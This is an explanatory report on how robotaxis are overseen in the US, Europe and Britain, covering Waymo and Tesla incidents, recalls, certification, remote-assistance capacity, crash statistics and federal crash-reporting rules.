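On the day the NTSB opened its Austin investigation, a Waymo hit a child on a street beside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a queue of five cars waiting at a stop sign. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car, went round its front and ran into the road between it and a large SUV. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked but struck her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

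Remote staff were well placed to help in this case because the car stopped almost immediately and stayed there. A worker in Novi called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. Cruise's car, by contrast, had begun to pull over before its remote staff could connect.

Whether a human driver would have hit the girl harder depends on the driver. Suppose, for illustration, that she came into view 5 metres ahead and that any vehicle brakes at 7 m/s².

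| Speed on approach | Brakes after 0.3 seconds | Brakes after 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at about 10 mph | Hits her at 17 mph |
| 10 mph | Stops in time | Hits her at about 8 mph |

A computer that reacts in 0.3 seconds does much better than a person travelling at the same speed. But a person who had already slowed to 10 mph because of the school and the queue would have hit her more gently than the computer did at 17 mph. Comparing the two at the same speed therefore leaves out what careful drivers do best, which is slowing down in advance.

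In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Outsiders can learn little from Waymo's reply, because the public copy includes the agency's questions but leaves the answers blank. NHTSA asked where the remote staff were and how long the connection delayed them, which it had not asked in its December letter about school buses.

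### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Most of what the public knows about remote staff comes from an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts. In February 2026 he sent 14 questions to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Markey's office (2026) published the results on 31 March. None of the seven would disclose how often its remote workers step in.

Waymo disclosed more about its staffing. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in the Philippines. A US-based emergency team handles collisions and interactions with police. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* adds that a substantial share of Waymo's remote workers have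 no US driving licence, and that each company decides for itself how much connection delay is unsafe.

Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and is working on legislation. The worker who answered "No" was in Michigan, though much of the attention went to the overseas staff. Someone who has never driven in the United States may well be less familiar with its school buses, but it would be more useful to know how often workers receive requests, and even more useful to know how often their answers are wrong for each type of question. A company could publish those error rates without revealing anything about how its software works.

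### When every car asks at once

One worker for 43 cars is enough as long as the cars need help at different times. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco caused them to need help at the same time. The outage affected 130,000 customers at its peak and put out traffic lights at major junctions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed Waymos stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

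Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car would sometimes ask a remote helper to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers. Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and brought the cars back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive.

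A rough calculation shows how suddenly such a system can become overloaded. It uses Waymo's figures from the following March, 70 agents and 3,000 cars, and the other numbers are invented. If each answer takes 30 seconds, the agents can handle 140 requests a minute. On a normal day each car sends one request an hour, which makes 50 requests a minute across the fleet, so no car waits long.

Now suppose a blackout hits the area where 600 of the cars are, and each of them reaches a dark signal and asks for confirmation after every three minutes of driving. The other 2,400 cars still send a total of 40 requests a minute, so the agents can answer only 100 a minute from the blackout area. Each of the 600 cars then gets an answer only once every six minutes. It drives for three of those minutes and waits at a junction for the other three, so about 300 cars are blocking junctions at any moment.

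This was a common-cause failure because the power cut disabled the traffic lights and used up the remote helpers' capacity within the same few minutes. No car was broken, and testing one car at one dark signal would have revealed no fault. Human drivers lost the lights too, but they didn't have to wait for anyone's permission to cross.

A stopped robotaxi may endanger other people even when its passengers are safe. School Bus Fleet reports that hundreds of Waymos stalled in junctions during the blackout and blocked emergency vehicles. In a separate incident in Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo by hand.

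Waymo's remedy was to have its cars send fewer confirmation requests. It had introduced the requests as a precaution in the early days of the service, and Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the company was now adapting them to its larger fleet and giving the cars more information about power failures. This should prevent another backlog, but more cars will cross dark junctions without human confirmation, so any flaw in how the software handles those junctions will affect the whole fleet with fewer people in a position to notice it. Keeping trained staff in reserve would preserve the human check, but Waymo would have to pay them to wait for a rare event. It could also limit the number of cars in each area to what its staff could handle in an emergency.

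### Faults that come back after a recall

Other problems besides those with school buses also returned after a fix. In April and May 2026, several Waymos failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones on freeways in Arizona and California. One couple told CBS News that their car drove into a construction zone and sped up, with police in pursuit. Waymo paused freeway rides in four areas and in June recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. An earlier recall, in May, dealt with flooded roads. On faster roads, a car might detect a flooded lane it couldn't safely cross and slow down without stopping, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

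On 5 November three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Cars that share software tend to make the same mistake, whereas three human drivers would each have had a separate chance to notice the closure. The next day another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo said the construction-zone encounters caused no collisions or injuries.

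California's DMV responded within a week, on 11 November, by barring Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets the same day, although the order applied only in California.

The Austin school district had made a similar case a year earlier, citing 19 recorded violations, but Waymo rejected its narrower demand. The DMV could impose its restriction without Waymo's agreement, and will lift it only when the company shows that it has corrected the problem.

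## Who checks the companies, 2016 to 2026

California barred Waymo from its freeways only after the company's cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Public officials in the United States mostly oversee automated cars this way, acting after failures have happened. Europe and Britain have chosen to examine more in advance. Waymo's very good crash record is the strongest reason to doubt that they need to.

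### What anyone examines before launch

Under US self-certification, a manufacturer declares that a model meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and can then put it on the road. The standards cover equipment and crash protection, such as brakes, lamps, mirrors and airbags. FMVSS 127, issued in 2024, includes tests of whether automatic emergency braking detects pedestrians and stops for them, but manufacturers don't have to comply until September 2029. No standard they must meet today tests whether software can recognise a pedestrian or stop for a school bus. A company can therefore honestly certify an automated car before any outsider has examined how it drives. NHTSA can test cars, investigate them and seek recalls only after the company has certified them.

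This approach gets new technology into use quickly and makes clear who is responsible for it. Under the main alternatives, some of the checking happens before the technology is in use.

| Arrangement | What it examines before launch | Who examines it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US self-certification | Equipment, not driving | The manufacturer | In force; NHTSA is rewriting standards that assume a driver |
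| California permits | The company's application, test record and safety plans | The DMV, plus the CPUC for paid rides | In force |
| EU type approval | Safety management, technical documents, and track and road tests | A national authority and the testing firms it appoints | In force for fully automated cars since 2022 |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Whether the car can drive itself safely and legally, and whether the company is fit to run it | The government | Passed; government planned the full scheme for the second half of 2027 |
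| UN rules on automated driving | Safety management, a safety case and tests | Authorities in each country that adopts them | Not yet in force |

State rules vary widely. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) notes that California requires several permits and is more demanding than other states. Texas began requiring state authorization in 2026, but bases it largely on the company's own statements about its cars.

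European type approval is less independent than it looks. An authority must approve a model before the manufacturer can sell it, but private firms called technical services do much of the testing, and the manufacturer usually pays them. Outsiders may also learn little from the result. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the Dutch file on Tesla's driver assistance was sealed.

British law requires an automated car to drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human. A named company is responsible for how the car drives, and withholding safety information from the government or giving it false information can be a crime. The law also provides for inspectors who can enter premises and demand data. Like Britain's air and rail investigators, they investigate incidents to find causes rather than assign blame. People tend to speak more freely to an investigator who isn't building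 a case against them, which matters when the best witness is a remote operator afraid of losing their job. The transport secretary both appoints the inspectors and authorises the cars, so the inspectors are less separate from the regulator than the NTSB is from NHTSA.

A UN working party agreed on a draft of the global rules in January 2026, with a final vote planned for June. A regulation adopted in June usually takes effect around the following January. The United States doesn't take part in the UN system of mutual type approval, so NHTSA would have to write the rules into its own standards.

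All of these arrangements work less well when software changes after launch. Waymo's service had been running for years when its fleet received the release that led cars to pass stopped school buses. European rules require a manufacturer to report an update that affects its approval, but the manufacturer is the first to judge whether an update does.

### A car without a brake pedal

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began paid rides in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an inquiry the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 cars. Tesla had certified that the Cybercab met all applicable federal standards. One of them, the brake standard FMVSS 135, requires a foot control.

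A week later NHTSA sent Tesla a Special Order with 21 requests, which the company had to answer under oath. In one request, the agency asked which standards Tesla thinks don't apply to a car with no driver (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). Tesla's main defence is probably that some standards don't apply to such a car. In other requests, NHTSA asked whether Tesla certified the car with temporary controls attached and then removed them (Primary Ignition, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand*). The law forbids manufacturers from disabling required safety equipment.

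Tesla has a reasonable argument that the missing brake pedal isn't dangerous. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the pedal requirement for cars without manual controls while keeping the same limits on stopping distance. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that a passenger could press a pedal and interfere with the automated system. But NHTSA said the existing standards stay in force until it finishes the rule, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026).

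Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had faced a similar inquiry into its self-certification. It then applied for an exemption, and in July 2026 NHTSA excused its cars from parts of eight standards. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 cars a year for two years, and the agency can set operating conditions and widen them as the technology matures. This gives NHTSA some control over the driving before anything goes wrong, which it doesn't have over a self-certified car.

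Tesla asked for eight more weeks to answer NHTSA's questions about the Cybercab's safety and got until 30 October. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's public reply is a single sentence declaring the whole file confidential. NHTSA can read the answers, and its chief counsel decides whether the confidentiality claim is justified. By early November the agency had not found that the Cybercab broke any standard, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*.

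Koopman predicted in IBTimes Australia's *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi* that regulators could take years to resolve a "creative interpretation" of the rules while the cars kept running. Even a quick decision would address only equipment such as pedals and mirrors. Whether a Cybercab meets equipment standards doesn't determine how well it drives.

### How far away a reviewer has to be

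Engineering standards do address the driving system, and they say how separate its reviewers should be from its designers. ISO 26262 has four grades of independence:

- **I0:** the review is recommended, and if it takes place, someone other than the author should do it.
- **I1:** someone other than the author must do it.
- **I2:** the reviewer must come from outside the author's team and report to a different immediate manager.
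- **I3:** the reviewer must come from outside the author's department, with separate management, resources and authority over release.

ISO 26262 requires reviewers to be more independent as the danger rises, and at the strictest safety level, the overall safety assessment requires grade I3. An I3 reviewer can still be an employee of the same company, so the grades measure independence from the design team, not from the company's financial interests. Another limitation is that the standard deals with malfunctions, and the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian may have worked as designed.

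UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole automated system and an independent assessment of its argument and evidence. Koopman led the original drafting. The standard lists many hazards and conditions that the company must address or justify leaving out, but it sets no maximum crash rate. For Cruise's pullover, a safety case would have had to claim that moving after a collision was safe, and an assessor could have asked how the software determined that nobody was under the car. The assessor may work for the company if the company can show enough independence. No federal rule requires anyone to follow UL 4600.

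A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In 2009, an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and that the independent adviser had not properly challenged them.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator with full power to refuse approval, in this case the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), delegates much of the certification work to the manufacturer's own employees. One feature of the aircraft, called MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and key FAA staff didn't know. False sensor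 readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it properly. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees doing the FAA's work. Delegating this work to the manufacturer is hard to avoid because it employs most of the people who understand the design, and airliners had become extremely safe under this system. In 2020 Congress kept the system but gave the FAA a say in who does the work and banned company managers from interfering. US law does not give a car company's in-house assessor the same protection from interference.

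### The case for judging by results

Reviewers can miss things, and if the cars are safer than human drivers, each month of review allows harm that the cars could have prevented. On this view, a company should put its cars on the road carefully, publish the results, and be judged by its crash record. Waymo cites RAND modelling which found that deploying earlier could prevent more harm than deploying later, even if the cars were at first only slightly better than human drivers. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices, complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the record of human drivers.

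Waymo's record supports this argument. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's own safety researchers, covers 56.7 million miles without a driver. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark. Injury crashes were 96% lower at junctions, 92% lower for those involving pedestrians, and 82% lower for those involving cyclists or motorcyclists.

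Waymo has since extended the comparison on its website to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published its own analysis in July 2026, described in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The insurer Swiss Re also worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims.

| Analysis | Driverless miles | Compared with human drivers |
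|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | 85% fewer serious-injury crashes |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% fewer serious-injury crashes, 82% fewer injury crashes |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | 92% fewer injury claims, 88% fewer property-damage claims |
| IIHS | About 50 million | 81% fewer injury crashes, 68% fewer crashes a person would normally report to police |

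The percentages depend on how researchers estimate how often human drivers crash. Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to police, and raises the human crash rate to account for them. Without that correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, which is still very large. IIHS's figures also vary by city, with a 76% reduction in Phoenix, a 35% reduction in San Francisco and a 4% increase in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that differences in what people report to police may explain some of San Francisco's result.

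Automated cars' crashes also injure people less often partly because many of the cars are empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied federal crash reports from several operators and found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Empty cars explained roughly 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven cars in how often a crash caused an injury. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle also fell by 82%. This is a good answer, but empty cars still affect the injury figures.

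Jang also compared who hit whom, which doesn't require mileage data. In the more serious rear-end crashes, an automated car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers, the two types of crash are equally common. Together, these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been much safer on average than human drivers on the city streets where they operate.

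A six-month delay might have led to roughly 19 more serious-injury crashes, if human drivers had covered the miles that Waymo's cars drove in four cities in the first half of 2026. Waymo estimates that its cars had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, or about one fewer for every 5 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total in those cities at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles. The cars drove about 92 million more miles there in the next six months.

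That is a real drawback, but it counts against review only if review keeps cars off the road and those cars are safer than human drivers. An assessor can examine a company's safety case while its cars are already operating. A company launching its first service has no track record, so nobody knows whether delaying it would lead to more deaths or fewer.

### How many miles are enough

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so a record has to be far longer to reveal anything about them. Suppose fatal crashes happen at random at a constant rate r per mile. The chance of having none in N miles is

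e^(−rN).

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−rN) = 0.05 gives rN ≈ 3, so

r ≈ 3/N.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, used this reasoning. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. To cover that distance, 100 cars would have to drive day and night at 25 mph for about twelve and a half years without a death.

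Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far, but the calculation works only for a record with no deaths, and each death raises the bound. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was not at fault, but crash comparisons normally count every crash regardless of blame.

| Fatal crashes in the record | 95% upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
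|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/N | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7/N | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3/N | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8/N | 711 million |

Measuring the death rate to within about 20% would take nearly 100 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate. The national average is also a poor benchmark for a fleet that mostly drives on city streets. Waymo accepts that it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare deaths, but it does have enough to compare serious injuries. Its figures imply about 58 expected serious-injury crashes and three actual ones, a gap far too large to be luck.

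### What a good average can hide

A fleet can have a low average crash rate and still repeat one dangerous mistake. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have about 377 injury crashes in 100 million miles, and its own cars about 67. If a software fault caused five more crashes, each injuring a child beside a school bus, Waymo's total would rise to 72, and its reduction relative to human drivers would fall from 82% to 81%. The violations that led to Waymo's school-bus recall didn't affect these figures, because nobody reported a collision.

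The averages also leave out freeways, where Waymo has recently had the most trouble. California's ban in November concerned freeways. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets because the company has driven too few freeway miles for a separate freeway comparison.

A new software release can introduce a new fault, but Waymo combines miles from all its releases. This is common in vehicle safety research, and much of the software carries over from one release to the next. Waymo's fleet drove about 16 million miles before the school-bus fix reached every car. Driving that far without a death shows only that the death rate is probably below 19 per 100 million miles, or 17 times the national average. By the time a fleet has driven far enough to reveal a rare fault, the company will usually have replaced the software.

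The crash record is still the best evidence of how the cars have performed overall, and no document review could provide it. But it can't show whether next week's release is safe, and it shows little about a company that has just started.

### Crash reports that the companies write

The record also depends on what companies report. NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, is the only national source of data on these crashes. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) made several changes from 16 June 2025:

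- Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) notes that they previously had one day to report a death.
- They no longer have to report minor damage below about $1,000 to an automated car, unless it was the only vehicle involved or it hit something.
- For Level 2 systems, a crash no longer counts just because someone towed a vehicle away.

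A company that reports late or untruthfully risks penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, capped at about $139 million. NHTSA estimates that the changes cut the industry's paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

Dropping trivial scrapes from the reporting requirement was sensible. When IIHS prepared the data for its study, it removed a quarter of the records because they didn't describe a crash on a public road with the automation driving, and it judged 78% of the rest too minor for a person to report to police. But the order still doesn't require companies to report mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate unless a company volunteers the figure. In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked the agency to require monthly mileage by location and to stop companies from blacking out entire crash narratives.

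NHTSA declined to change the order. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, the agency explains that it designed the order as an early warning of defects, not as a scorecard. It can ask for mileage when it investigates. It also rejected independent verification of the reports because that would delay them and add to companies' costs. Avoiding delay is a fair reason not to verify reports before they arrive, but someone could still check a sample afterwards.

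The order covers only crashes, so a company doesn't have to report a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA has to learn of such failures from cameras, complaints or the press. In September 2026, for example, someone sent the agency three videos with a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) shows that the agency opened a review in October.

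Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the name of the automation version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative. These are the parts most likely to explain why a crash happened. Tesla used to withhold the narratives of its robotaxi crashes. After they became public in May 2026, Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that a remote operator had been driving in at least two of the crashes. In one, the operator drove over a kerb and into a metal fence. Without the narratives, outsiders would probably have attributed both crashes to the software.

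Tesla still withholds some accounts of its crashes. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) lists four minor crashes in the driverless service, none with injuries, and four in test cars with human drivers. Tesla blacked out the accounts of all four test-car crashes, which included one at 53 mph and two with injuries.

Published narratives have gaps too. Jang found that at least 18 of 241 narratives left out an injury that the same report recorded in its coded fields. In 26 cases, the recorded damage indicated that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but a language model that classified the crashes from the narratives identified it as such in only 7. Jang attributes this to how operators frame their accounts, although the model's mistakes may have contributed. Cruise had left the dragging out of two reports, and NHTSA had based its 40%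 claim for Autosteer on incomplete data from Tesla.

### What each side wants to change

Waymo wants to keep the decision to release software inside the company. It tests every release against its own criteria, maintains a safety case and publishes its results for others to check. It also had an outside auditor examine its remote assistance programme, which Waymo says conforms to industry best practice. Such an audit can find poor training or missing procedures, but it might miss a badly worded question like the one that led a Waymo to drive past a school bus in Austin.

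The US Department of Transportation wants one national system. In a July 2026 letter to Congress, quoted in Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked for a voluntary pilot programme that could override state laws, mandatory safety management systems and national data sharing. NHTSA is also putting $5 million into a three-year partnership with an affiliate of SAE International to gather data for the first US performance standards for automated driving. Those standards would fill the largest gap in self-certification but are years away. If Congress overrides the states first, it could remove California's power to withdraw a permit before any federal body has a similar one.

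In June 2026 NHTSA also withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme that would have included independent assessments of companies' safety processes. It has not adopted the NTSB's recommendation, made after the Tempe crash, to require safety reports from companies testing on public roads and evaluate them.

Many safety engineers want an independent assessor to examine the safety case before launch and after major changes, as UL 4600 provides. Others would add a driving test. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried one at the University of Michigan on Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, using simulation and a test track. One part of the test covers specific skills and the other covers overall driving. The system showed 6 of the 14 required skills and crashed about once every 330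 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. The test also exposed dangerous situations that the researchers hadn't known about.

An outside body could repeat a test like this for each major release without seeing the company's code or relying on its account of events. The test can catch a system that is plainly not ready. But Autoware.Universe is far less capable than a commercial robotaxi, so the trial doesn't show whether the test could tell a good system from one with a single rare and dangerous fault.
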